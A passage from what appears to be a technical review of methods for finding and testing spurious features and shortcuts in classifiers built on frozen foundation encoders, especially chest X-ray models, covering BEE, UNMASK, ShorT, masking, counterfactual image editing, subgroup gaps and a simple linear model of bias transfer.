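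An autoencoder's features also depend on its training data. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat-formatted text but did not carry over when the same language model processed ordinary web text. They also warn that if two properties always occur together in the training data, a feature may have several interpretations that only other data can separate. An autoencoder trained on an archive where nearly every pneumothorax has a drain might learn one feature for both. An auditor looking at the X-rays that activate it would see collapsed lungs and might approve it.

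Training may also fail to represent rare features separately, because a feature present in one X-ray in 10,000 adds little to the average reconstruction error. Such a feature could still matter a great deal to the patients whose X-rays contain it.

### Reading shortcuts from a head's weights

CLIP and similar encoders place images and text in the same embedding space, so an auditor can compare a head's weights with the embeddings of words. Păduraru and colleagues use this in a method called BEE, which starts the weights for each class at the text embedding of its name, such as "fire truck". Training on labelled images then moves the weights towards whatever else helps to predict the class.

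To find out where the weights have moved, BEE needs a list of phrases. A captioning model describes the training images, another program extracts phrases from the captions, and a filter removes those that refer to the classes themselves. For each class k and remaining phrase c, the score is

score(k, c) = w_k · e_c − the smallest value of w_j · e_c for any class j

where w_k is the weights for class k and e_c is the embedding of the phrase. The score is high when a phrase matches one class much better than some other class. BEE then keeps the highest-scoring phrases for each class.

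For the ImageNet class "crossword", the top phrases include "reading a newspaper", which often accompanies a crossword, and "crochet squares", which presumably look like one. BEE gives both the same kind of score, so a person still has to work out why a phrase is on the list.

To test the phrases, the researchers had an image generator make 1,000 pictures for each prompt and checked them by hand. A head on CLIP recognised every peafowl in the plain pictures but only 5.3% of them in the pictures with firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck", although none showed one. The result is less clear for Bernese Mountain Dogs next to shrimp and pasta. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 10.6%, but the head predicted "American lobster", the class BEE had linked to shrimp, in only 37.2% of the pictures. In about half of the pictures it gave some other wrong answer, perhaps because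 of the pasta or the table.

The effect may also depend on the image generator. In a small test with 20 ChatGPT-4o pictures of a peafowl and a firefighter, accuracy fell only to 50%, though every wrong prediction was still "fire truck".

BEE's main advantage over slice discovery is that it needs no errors to study. In one experiment, Păduraru and colleagues removed the conflict group from the training data, for instance all the waterbirds photographed on land. They then trained heads with a penalty for favouring any class based on BEE's phrases. In the bird photographs, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% with random irrelevant phrases. It also rose from 18.6% to 31.3% for online comments, but hardly at all for celebrity photographs.

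In the written notes from MIMIC-CXR, BEE also linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding", since notes on healthy patients often say that the examination showed nothing. When the phrase was added to every note, the share of abnormal cases that the classifier recognised fell by 2.2%. The effect is small but could be dangerous, because the errors are missed diseases.

### Do these shortcuts survive fine-tuning?

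Păduraru and colleagues say that the shortcuts BEE finds in a head on a frozen encoder persist after full fine-tuning. Their main evidence is indirect. They tested the same generated pictures on dozens of other networks that, like the head, were trained on ImageNet, and many failed in the same way. For example, AlexNet recognised 4.6% of the peafowl pictured with firemen, and one version of ResNet-50 recognised 30.1%. These networks don't use CLIP, which suggests that the shortcut comes mainly from the ImageNet photographs. But another version of ResNet-50, with the same design and a newer training method, recognised 80.1%, so the data is not the only influence.

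The supplementary results allow a more direct comparison because they include two versions of each of three pretrained vision transformers, one with a linear head on the frozen network and one fully fine-tuned. The table shows the percentage of pictures each version classified correctly.

| Network and version | Peafowl with firemen | Dog alone | Dog with shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, frozen | 79.2 | 99.9 | 84.6 |
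| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 88.9 | 95.8 | 59.1 |
| ViT-L/16, frozen | 97.4 | 100.0 | 72.5 |
| ViT-L/16, fine-tuned | 92.1 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| ViT-H/14, frozen | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 99.4 | 98.5 | 86.4 |

All six versions recognised every peafowl when it was alone. Fine-tuning made ViT-B less sensitive to firemen but more sensitive to shrimp and pasta, while ViT-L changed in the opposite direction. The fine-tuned versions also take larger images, so fine-tuning may not explain all the differences. Some sensitivity remained in nearly every case, but the amount in the frozen version did not reliably predict the amount after fine-tuning.

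BEE can only name things that the captions mention. The researchers suggest that an encoder's embeddings may also not preserve pixel-level features. That seems less likely to be the obstacle with CLIP, because Ramos and colleagues could predict a photograph's compression from CLIP's embeddings with a linear probe. The more basic problem is that captions are unlikely to mention compression, so it would never appear on BEE's list.

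### Guesses written as rules

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ask a language model to propose shortcuts as short pieces of code. Their main test case is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers often take shortcuts on this task, such as predicting a contradiction whenever the second sentence contains "not".

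The language model receives batches of training examples without their labels and suggests patterns that should not matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a rule that returns true or false for any pair of sentences, such as whether they share more than two words. The pipeline repairs faulty rules and merges duplicates. It tests whether each rule predicts a label in one part of the data, then repeats the test on another. In the main experiment, the pipeline reduced 625 suggestions to 172 distinct rules and selected ten of them.

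A rule can predict the label in the data even if the classifier ignores it, so the next step is to test the classifier on edited examples. One language model rewrites a sentence pair so that the rule no longer applies but the correct answer stays the same, and another checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the label the rule predicts falls consistently, the classifier relies on the rule or on something else the edit changed. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct answer.

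The tests confirmed nine of the ten rules for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older models whose shortcuts researchers had already studied. Removing the overlap of more than two words had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "implies" by an average of 15 points. The two models learned from the same examples, so an audit of the data alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

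The rule that failed for both models had the strongest association with its label. It applies when the first sentence contains a word such as "always" and the second contains one such as "never". Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a rule that is strongly associated with a label. However, the average change in probability was 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.9 points for a confirmed rule about negation. The failed rule applied to only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

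The edits also can't show whether a pattern is spurious. In a test on toxic online comments, the rule with the largest effect detected insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which a classifier may be right to use. In film reviews, by contrast, the pipeline confirmed none of the 13 rules it tested, all about words such as "excellent" or "bad", because replacing these words while preserving the opinion hardly changed the predictions.

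Writing rules as code limits what the method can find. Code can count words or check sentence length, but it can't easily identify a style or a topic. A rule that recognizes a portable X-ray by its look would be even harder to write, because it would probably need another trained classifier.

### Describing the sounds a classifier uses

Bolaños and colleagues combine explanations with language models to find shortcuts in sound classifiers. They built five datasets in which one sound usually accompanied another, such as laughter with applause, and five versions without the second sound. They trained a separate classifier on each dataset, using a frozen audio encoder.

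For each recording, the pipeline silenced different segments to see which ones affected the prediction and kept only the most important tenth. Six audio-language models described what remained. Another language model condensed the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts, and the pipeline kept the concepts that at least three of the six models agreed on.

Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse when the second sound was absent, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. The pipeline clearly named three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birds, it described wind only as "continuous sound". One of the six audio-language models identified the wind, but the pipeline discarded that answer because the models had to agree.

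The researchers report no false alarms on the other six classifiers, five trained on clean data and one that hadn't learned its shortcut. Such controls are valuable because some of the embedding detectors in ShortKit-ML flagged even random noise. But the researchers counted a false alarm only if the pipeline named the planted sound. For the clean applause classifier, it returned "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The researchers attribute the beeps to abruptly cut music and the explosions to misidentified applause. An auditor who didn't know which sound to expect would have had to investigate all three.

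The samples are also small. Finding three of four shortcuts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and raising no false alarms on six classifiers is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to almost 40%.

### Why recall is unknown

Recall is the share of a model's spurious features that a method finds. Researchers can calculate it when they plant the features themselves, as in the audio study, because they know how many there are. In a real encoder, nobody knows the total, so a list of 50 confirmed features could be nearly complete or only a small part of the full set.

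Testing a method on planted features measures its recall only for features of the same kind. If a method finds 19 of 20 printed labels that researchers added to X-rays, an auditor has good reason to expect it to find other printed labels, but little evidence about whether it would find a slight blur from one type of scanner. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations were especially poor at revealing planted signals that were hard to see. Researchers can plant blurs too, but they can't plant a kind of feature they haven't thought of.

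Tests of whether a method can rediscover known features have the same limitation. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests whether autoencoders can recover labelled visual concepts from DINOv3, a general image encoder, without using the labels. The autoencoders did this better than simpler methods on almost every measure, but the paper presents the result as validation of the tool and claims no new discoveries. In the test on toxic comments, UNMASK's rules covered six of the eight identity groups that people had labelled in the data, missing "male" and "female". That 75% recall applies only to labelled identity groups and doesn't measure recall for shortcuts in general.

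Even a large search can miss an obvious spurious feature. An earlier study of ImageNet used looser criteria than Neuhaus and colleagues did and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it missed the bird feeder.

Comparing two searches can give an estimate of how many spurious features remain unfound, but the estimate can be too low. If one method finds 60 features, another finds 50 and they have 30 in common, ecologists' capture-recapture formula puts the total at 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two methods together have found 80, so about 20 would remain. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every feature is equally easy to find. Two methods that both rely on a person recognising objects will miss many of the same features, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out features that neither method can detect.

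A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a collection of human preferences between AI answers, and in one of its six parts, none of 95 candidate rules passed the statistical tests. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the search whether that part has no superficial patterns or has patterns their rules can't express.

An auditor can estimate an upper limit on a product's error rate more easily than on the number of undiscovered features. If a finished product misses none of 300 randomly chosen patients with untreated pneumothorax, its miss rate for such patients is probably below 1%, whatever shortcuts it contains. This limit holds only for patients and equipment like those in the sample, so a shortcut that does no harm there could still cause errors at another hospital.

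## Testing whether a downstream model uses the feature

To find out whether a model uses a feature, an auditor has to change something and see whether the output changes. The auditor can edit the input, for instance by erasing a chest drain from an X-ray, much as UNMASK's edits remove a pattern from a sentence. The auditor can also change how strongly the network represents the feature, or how strongly the feature correlates with the diagnosis in the head's training data, as PathoROB's experiments did for hospitals and diagnoses. Comparing error rates between groups of patients is easier and much more common, but the results are the hardest to interpret because the auditor hasn't changed anything.

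### Turning the encoding of age up and down

Many diseases are more common in older patients, so a model that uses age isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) proposed a test called ShorT for such cases. They count the use of age as a shortcut if it makes the model's errors more uneven across ages without making the model much more accurate.

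Their main example is a network that detects pleural effusion in the NIH archive. The test has four steps:

1. Attach a second head, which predicts the patient's age, to the same encoder and train everything together. During training, each head sends corrections back to the encoder, and the researchers multiply the age head's corrections by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the encoder represent age more strongly, a negative one makes it discard age, and zero gives the ordinary network.
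2. Repeat this with 25 factors and five random starting points for each, which gives 125 networks.
3. Freeze each encoder and train a linear probe for age. The probe's average error in years shows how strongly the encoder represents age. A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the mean age for everyone was wrong by 13.6, so the errors should spread across most of this range.
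4. Measure how unevenly each network's errors fall across ages, and check whether the unevenness changes with the strength of the encoding.

For the last step, Brown and colleagues fit two curves for the chance that the network reports an effusion, one for patients who have an effusion and one for patients who don't:

log-odds of a positive call = c + s × age

separation = (|s with effusion| + |s without effusion|) / 2

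A separation of 0 means neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate rises or falls steadily with age. At 0.02, the odds of a positive call change by about 22% per decade, because e^(0.02 × 10) ≈ 1.22. A network that does equally badly on the youngest and oldest patients could still score near 0, since the curves only capture steady trends.

If the errors are uneven because the network uses age, networks that encode less information about age should have more even errors. Brown and colleagues tested this on the original data and on two altered versions, one biased and one balanced. To make the biased version, they dropped mostly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. In the balanced version, patients with and without effusion had similar ages.

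| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation of probe error with separation | p-value | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 | 0.882 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 | 0.901 |
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.883 |

A large probe error means weak encoding, so a negative correlation means that networks with less age information had more evenly distributed errors. The correlation was strong in the biased data, weak in the original data and absent in the balanced data, as expected if the test works. The biased networks also had the highest AUC, so a developer choosing by AUC would have preferred them.

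The experiment also confirms that probing a network reveals little about whether it uses a feature. Among networks whose probe error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0384 with biased data and 0.0016 with balanced data. Those separations correspond to changes of 47% and 1.6% per decade, even though the networks encoded age about equally well.

### When the gap stays the same

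Brown and colleagues also tested a skin-condition model that was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Making the model's encoding of age weaker or stronger did not systematically change the separation (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), even though the model looked like a clear case of an age shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and the separation was between 0.058 and 0.076.

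If the model missed acne in older patients because it used their age, removing age information should have helped. It didn't reliably help, so the main cause is probably something else. Acne may look different in older skin, the training data may include too few examples of it, or the labels and photographs may be worse for some ages. The right repair depends on the cause, since balancing ages in the training data would do little about poor labels.

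However, the acne correlation of −0.18 is almost as strong as the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. With roughly a hundred networks in each test, a difference that small could easily be chance. Training more networks would also make a weak correlation significant without changing the model. Brown and colleagues say that ShorT detects whether a shortcut is present in a training setup but doesn't measure its strength or impact.

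The result was clearer for race and enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly) in CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly had more uneven errors between Black and White patients, with a correlation of 0.47. (The correlation is positive here because the researchers measured encoding by the probe's AUC instead of its error.) Some of the networks that encoded race less were fairer than the ordinary network and just as accurate. In the biased effusion data, by contrast, suppressing age roughly halved the separation but slightly reduced accuracy.

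Applying ShorT to a foundation model requires the weights and more than a hundred training runs per task, because it retrains the encoder for every setting. A company that receives only embeddings can't run it. Kim and colleagues subtracted sex from frozen embeddings and retrained the heads. Their experiment is a version of this test that takes less compute but has only two settings. An auditor who wanted settings in between could add noise along the direction that predicts sex. Shrinking that part of the embedding would not work well, because a retrained head could compensate with larger weights.

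### Can pretraining be blamed for a gap?

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found men and women visibly separated in a foundation model's embeddings, and also compared how well downstream models built on it would work for different patients. The researchers used X-rays of 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients from CheXpert and kept 38,240 images for testing. The foundation model had been pretrained on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, most of them from India. Its developers provided only an interface that returns embeddings, so the researchers left the encoder frozen and trained three heads of increasing complexity. They compared these with a conventional network pretrained on everyday photographs and then fine-tuned on the CheXpert training images.

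They set each model's threshold so that 20% of all patients without a condition got a false alarm, and measured performance in each group as

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

They also resampled the test set to correct for age and disease differences between the groups. The three foundation-model heads had a J for "no finding" that was 6.8–7.8% lower for women than each model's average across groups, and a J for pleural effusion that was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients. The conventional network's differences were much smaller.

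The foundation model's embeddings differed significantly in ten of 12 statistical comparisons between the sexes or between racial groups, while the conventional network's differed significantly in four.

This is good evidence against using that frozen model on those patients without further work, but it can't show that pretraining caused the gaps. The two models differed in pretraining images, training method and whether the encoder was adapted to CheXpert. The researchers acknowledge that freezing the encoder may explain part of the difference, and that they knew too little about the training data to trace its origin. The foundation-model heads also performed worse overall, so the same absolute drop is a larger percentage of their average. The study didn't vary how strongly the embeddings represented sex or race, so it doesn't show that the heads used either.

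A better test of pretraining would change only the encoder and keep the type of head, its training data and the test patients the same. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* with nine public encoders. They trained a linear head on each encoder for each of 13 chest X-ray findings, then tested the resulting 117 models separately at the two hospitals that record race.

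No model had a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But at the threshold that all patients shared, false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert. In the median model, the group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 healthy images than the group with the fewest on MIMIC-CXR, and 6 more on CheXpert. ("Healthy" here means without the finding in question.)

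Lotfinia and colleagues then pretrained 22 encoders using three training methods, some with equal numbers of images from each racial group. They also included an untrained network with random weights. All of them showed the same pattern, so these gaps can arise without pretraining, from the images, the labels and the head's training data alone. The study did not test the foundation model from the 2023 study, whose larger gaps could still come partly from its pretraining.

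Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. This is sensible, but equal AUCs don't rule out a shortcut. Suppose a head detects one group and adds a fixed amount to the score of every patient in it. The order of scores within that group stays the same, so its AUC doesn't change. But more of its patients, both ill and healthy, cross the threshold. A shortcut based on race could therefore produce the pattern that Lotfinia and colleagues found, but so could a real difference in how sick the groups are, and they don't claim to have identified the cause. Of the 117 models, 88 still had significant differences in false alarms when they held the hospital, the type of X-ray view and the patient's age band constant.

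The AUC result also has limited sensitivity. On MIMIC-CXR, a typical model's AUC gap between the racial groups where it performed best and worst would have had to be about 0.08 to count as significant, even before the correction for testing many models. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.05, because some groups are small.

### Other comparisons on newer encoders

*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) kept one encoder, RAD-DINO, frozen and compared three designs built on top of it. The most complex design combined information from four of the encoder's layers. Race could be predicted from it with an AUC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.88 for the simplest design, but its performance gaps between racial groups weren't consistently larger.

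Gupta and colleagues also varied which four layers the complex design used. Early layers encoded race most weakly but gave some of the largest gaps. This comparison resembles ShorT without a slope, but it is weaker evidence because they tested only four combinations of layers, and changing the layers changes much more than the encoding of race. They also measured gaps only in AUC, which would miss a shift in one group's scores.

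A smaller gap isn't always better for patients. In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026) trained heads on patients of one sex and tested them on both. Their own encoder, RayDINO, was significantly less accurate on the sex its head wasn't trained on in all four comparisons, while two supervised encoders were in three and two. But RayDINO with a head trained only on the other sex was still more accurate, by about 0.01 AUC, than the supervised encoders with heads trained on the same sex as the test patients.

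Some performance gaps between groups come from the test itself. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) compares RAD-DINO with another encoder, MI2, and finds that both tend to do worse on the same groups. Average precision was 5% lower for outpatients, and 6% lower for images from one scanner maker than for images from the best-performing one. Average precision tends to fall when a condition is rarer, and outpatients are usually healthier, so part of the outpatient gap may come from the metric rather than from either encoder.

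*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a foundation model with board-certified radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model matched or beat the radiologists overall, with an AUC of 0.938 for pleural effusion, but its rate of missed diagnoses varied substantially more between groups than theirs did. If radiologists don't have the same gap on the same images, the model's gap is less likely to be due to one group's images being harder to read. With only 666 images, though, the smaller groups contain few patients with any one condition.

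### Hiding the part that should matter

Masking only requires the auditor to know where in the image the evidence should be, whereas group comparisons and ShorT require the auditor to suspect an attribute and have a record of it. Sourget and colleagues, whose networks could recognise pneumonia with the lungs hidden, made five versions of each archive. One contained whole images, two had the relevant region blacked out, and two showed only that region. In each pair, one mask followed the region's outline and the other was a box, because a lung blacked out along its outline still reveals its shape. They trained networks on every version and tested each network on all five.

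Training and testing a network on X-rays with the lungs masked out shows whether the rest of the image predicts the label. Training it on whole X-rays and testing it on masked ones shows whether an ordinary network learns to use the rest of the image. In a study of 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish archive, the rest of the image predicted all five conditions, and networks trained on whole X-rays had learned to use it. As the mask was enlarged step by step, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole image.

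A radiology resident who examined a sample of the masked X-rays found only two of the 35 conditions in images without lungs. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left visible. The networks were therefore probably using information that doctors don't use. That information seems to have been specific to the archive, since networks trained without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63 on American X-rays. But networks trained on whole images also did poorly there, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72.

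A fall in accuracy on masked images is harder to interpret. If a network was trained only on whole X-rays, blacking out part of an image may lower its accuracy because the result is unlike its training data, even if the network doesn't use the hidden part.

The glaucoma experiment shows what masking can miss. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the size of the disc with that of the cup, the hollow at its centre. Networks had an AUC of 0.78 when given only the disc, 0.68 with the whole photograph and close to chance without the disc. These results suggest that the networks relied on the disc for the same reason doctors do.

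Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the disc-shaped window slightly, but only for the photographs of patients with glaucoma. The AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. The network was using a larger visible area as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size is not by itself evidence of it. Disc size varies between populations, so this shortcut could cause more errors in some than in others. The network was trained on images where a black border makes the size of the disc obvious, and one trained on whole photographs may rely on disc size less. Still, hiding the disc could not have exposed this shortcut, because the spurious feature and the core feature are in the same place.

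### Editing the image

Counterfactual image editing is more precise than masking. A generative model produces a copy of a patient's X-ray with one feature added or removed. If everything else stays the same, any change in the downstream model's output must come from the edit.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, an editor that combines a generator of synthetic chest X-rays with a public tool that alters an existing image according to a written instruction. They took X-rays with no abnormal findings and made six edited copies of each, adding a different condition to each copy. They then checked whether a model's scores for the other conditions rose. This tests whether a model treats one disease as a sign of another, for instance by giving anyone who looks ill a higher score for every condition.

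All four models tested responded to conditions the researchers had not asked for. In ElixrB, a foundation model, scores for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose especially sharply, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another foundation model, was affected less, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 points.

These results depend on the editor changing only what the instruction said. A radiologist and a resident examined 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six conditions in the main test, the requested finding was present in 89–99% of cases. But the editor also enlarged the heart in 92% of images when asked for oedema, and in 35–50% when asked for other findings. When asked for an enlarged heart, it added oedema 46% of the time.

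Suppose an auditor asks an image editor to add a lung mass to 100 normal X-rays, and the editor also enlarges the heart in 40 of them. A perfect detector will report 40 enlarged hearts, and an auditor who trusts the editor will count them as 40 errors. Some of the oedema that ElixrB reported may likewise have been present in the edited images. To tell the model's errors from the editor's, the auditor has to compare the model's answers with what readers see in the edited images. This comparison is still incomplete because, as Cooke and colleagues warn, an editor may make subtle changes that a model can detect but people can't. Their readers also saw no real X-rays for comparison, which may have made the edited ones seem more realistic than they were.

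Extra changes are especially likely when the editor and the model under audit were trained on similar archives. Cooke and colleagues' generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR, where oedema and enlarged hearts often occur together. An editor trained on an archive of treated pneumothoraces could similarly learn to associate drains with collapsed lungs. When used to erase the drain, it might also re-expand the lung, and the pneumothorax score would then correctly fall because the lung no longer looked collapsed.

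Confining the edit to one region reduces this risk. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) describes one of *RoentMod*'s successors, an editor that blends the edited region back into the original image. It met the study's combined standard for a valid edit in 93.5% of 2,400 requests, 1.7 percentage points more than with the blending step alone, but about one edit in 15 still failed. The approach suits a drain better than a scanner's sharpness or a hospital's stain, which affect the whole image.

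An auditor can check any editor by using it to make a change that shouldn't matter, such as reproducing a normal X-ray as normal. If the model's scores shift anyway, the editing process itself is affecting them, and the auditor should subtract that shift from the main result or find a better editor.

Edited images can also help repair a model, although they may introduce a new shortcut. Cooke and colleagues trained a network on both real and edited X-rays, and its AUC improved for five of the six conditions on X-rays from outside hospitals. But because each edit added only one condition, the network learned to give lower scores to a second condition when one was already present.

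### What each test requires

A hospital that has only the finished product can compare groups and mask or edit images. Tests that change the encoding or the training data need cooperation from the developer or supplier.

| Test | Labels or other material | Access to the model | Retraining | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups | Diagnosis and group for each patient | Scores only | None | Performance differs between groups, for an unknown reason |
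| ShorT | Diagnosis and attribute | Encoder weights | Encoder and heads, about 125 times | The gap depends on how strongly the network encodes the attribute |
| Subtracting the attribute from the embedding | Diagnosis and attribute | Embeddings | Heads only | Heads on this encoder use the attribute, or something removed with it |
| Tying the feature to the diagnosis | Diagnosis and feature | Embeddings | Heads only | Heads on this encoder will use the feature if their training data rewards it |
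| Masking test images | Diagnosis and outline of the relevant region | Scores only | None | The model can use information outside the region |
| Masking training and test images | Diagnosis and outline of the relevant region | None, since the auditor trains a new network | A new network | The archive contains clues outside the region |
| Editing images | A tested editor and expert readers | Scores only | None | The output depends on the edited feature, or on something else the editor changed |

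## What an audit can establish before the task is known

Suppliers often release an encoder before anyone has decided what to build on it. At that stage an auditor can measure how strongly the encoder records an attribute. Whether the attribute will cause errors also depends on the task and on the data each customer trains with.

### A clue for one product, a distraction for another

Suppose an archive takes its pneumonia X-rays from a children's hospital and its healthy X-rays from a clinic for adults. A head trained on this archive to detect pneumonia can do well by recognising children, but it will then tend to miss pneumonia in adults. Age is a spurious feature for this product. The same encoder may also serve a product that looks for osteoporosis, where age is useful evidence because bones lose density with age wherever the patient lives.

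Nobody can certify an encoder as free of spurious features in general. Any feature it records could be useful for one task but happen to accompany an unrelated diagnosis in some archive. The only encoder that is safe for every task and archive is a useless one that gives all images the same embedding.

A supplier can still make narrower claims. Hardly any diagnosis depends on the make of the scanner, so an encoder that records little about scanners is better for nearly every customer. An encoder that records little about age, however, would be better for the pneumonia product but worse for the osteoporosis product.

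*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) similarly argues that a pretrained network should either not rely on where an object appears in the image or rely on it in a way that matches the new data. ImageNet pretraining passed some of this position bias on to fine-tuned networks, although they ended up with slightly less of it than networks trained from scratch.

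### A model with two numbers

A very small embedding is enough to show what the audit leaves open. Let y be the diagnosis, +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and let s be a spurious attribute, +1 for a child and −1 for an adult. Both values of each are equally common, and r is the correlation between y and s in the customer's training data. The attribute agrees with the diagnosis in a share (1 + r)/2 of patients, so at r = 0.8 the conflict group is 10% of the data. The embedding has two numbers:

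h₁ = a·y + noise

h₂ = b·s + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, so a and b measure how clearly the encoder separates ill from healthy and children from adults relative to the noise.

The customer trains a linear head by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimise the average of (y − w₁h₁ − w₂h₂)². Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

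(a² + 1)w₁ + abr·w₂ = a

abr·w₁ + (b² + 1)w₂ = br

Their solution has weights in the ratio

w₁ : w₂ = a(1 + b²(1 − r²)) : br

The head predicts "ill" when w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ is positive. In the conflict group s = −y, so the attribute pulls the score the wrong way, and the accuracy there is

Φ((a·w₁ − b·w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. For the other patients, the minus sign becomes a plus.

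With a = 1, b = 3 and r = 0.8, the weights are in the ratio 4.24 to 2.4. The conflict group's accuracy is then Φ((4.24 − 7.2)/4.87) = Φ(−0.61), or 27%. The table gives this case and three others, all with a = 1.

| b | r | Overall accuracy | Attribute agrees with diagnosis | Conflict group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 87% | 94% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 92% | 99% | 27% |
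| 0.3 | 0.8 | 85% | 85% | 82% |

The first three rows describe the same encoder, so an auditor would give it the same score each time. Yet one customer's product works equally well for everyone, while another's is wrong about most of the conflict group. The customer with the worst product also sees the highest overall accuracy. At a hospital where age is unrelated to the diagnosis, that product would be right 63% of the time, compared with 84% for a head that ignored age.

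### Which of the constants can an auditor measure?

An auditor can measure b with a probe. On balanced data, the best linear probe for s has accuracy Φ(b), which is 99.9% at b = 3 and 62% at b = 0.3. The correlation r is a property of the customer's archive, so a supplier who has never seen the archive cannot know it.

A supplier might hope to rule out harm for every possible r. As r rises towards 1, the conflict group's accuracy falls towards

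Φ((a² − b²) / √(a² + b²))

For a = 1 and b = 0.3 this is 81%, so even an archive where age and diagnosis coincide perfectly would do little damage. But an audit can't guarantee this before the task is known, because the accuracy also depends on a, which depends on the disease. If the encoder represents a subtle condition even more faintly than it represents age, the spurious feature can still outweigh the core feature. For example, with a = 0.2, b = 0.3 and r = 0.8, the conflict group's accuracy is 46%, compared with 58% at r = 0.

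An auditor can estimate *a* for the most likely tasks by training trial heads on balanced data. The supplier could then publish a curve for each task showing how the conflict group's accuracy falls as *r* rises, much as PathoROB's sweep does for hospitals. Customers who know their own *r* could look up roughly what accuracy to expect for that group.

The model relies on three simplifications that may not hold in practice: each property has its own number, the customer has unlimited training data, and the encoder stays frozen. Studies of how biases pass from pretrained models to downstream ones show which of these simplifications matter.

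### Yellow squares on photographs of dogs

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested whether a planted spurious feature carries over to downstream models. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network on them along with the rest of ImageNet, and adapted it to other image datasets that did not contain the square. They then pasted the square onto test images and counted how often a correct prediction became wrong. This happened more often than with a network pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. The difference appeared whether they retrained only the last layer or fine-tuned the whole network, although full fine-tuning reduced it. The number of dog photographs with squares made no consistent difference to the downstream models.

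The two-number model doesn't predict this. In that model, training doesn't lead the head to put weight on an attribute that never varies in the customer's data. Salman and colleagues explain the result with a linear classifier that starts from its pretrained weights. Training moves the weights only in directions spanned by the new examples. A small dataset leaves out many directions, and the weights keep their pretrained values along those.

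That argument doesn't cover a newly trained head on a frozen encoder. One possible explanation is that the embedding mixes the two properties. Suppose the square also shifts the number that records the disease:

h₁ = y + 2t + noise

where t is 1 if the image has a square and 0 otherwise. A head trained on images without squares is right 84% of the time. If someone adds a square to the images of healthy patients, the accuracy on them drops to 16%, with no correlation at all in the customer's data.

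Salman and colleagues also tried adding the square to the new training images at random, so that it was equally common in every class. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning, but only partly with a frozen encoder. The same happens with the mixed embedding. If half the training images have a square, the head can only move its threshold from 0 to 1, which raises accuracy for healthy patients with a square from 16% to 50%, still far short of 84%. To do better, the head would need another number in the embedding that records the square separately, which it could subtract.

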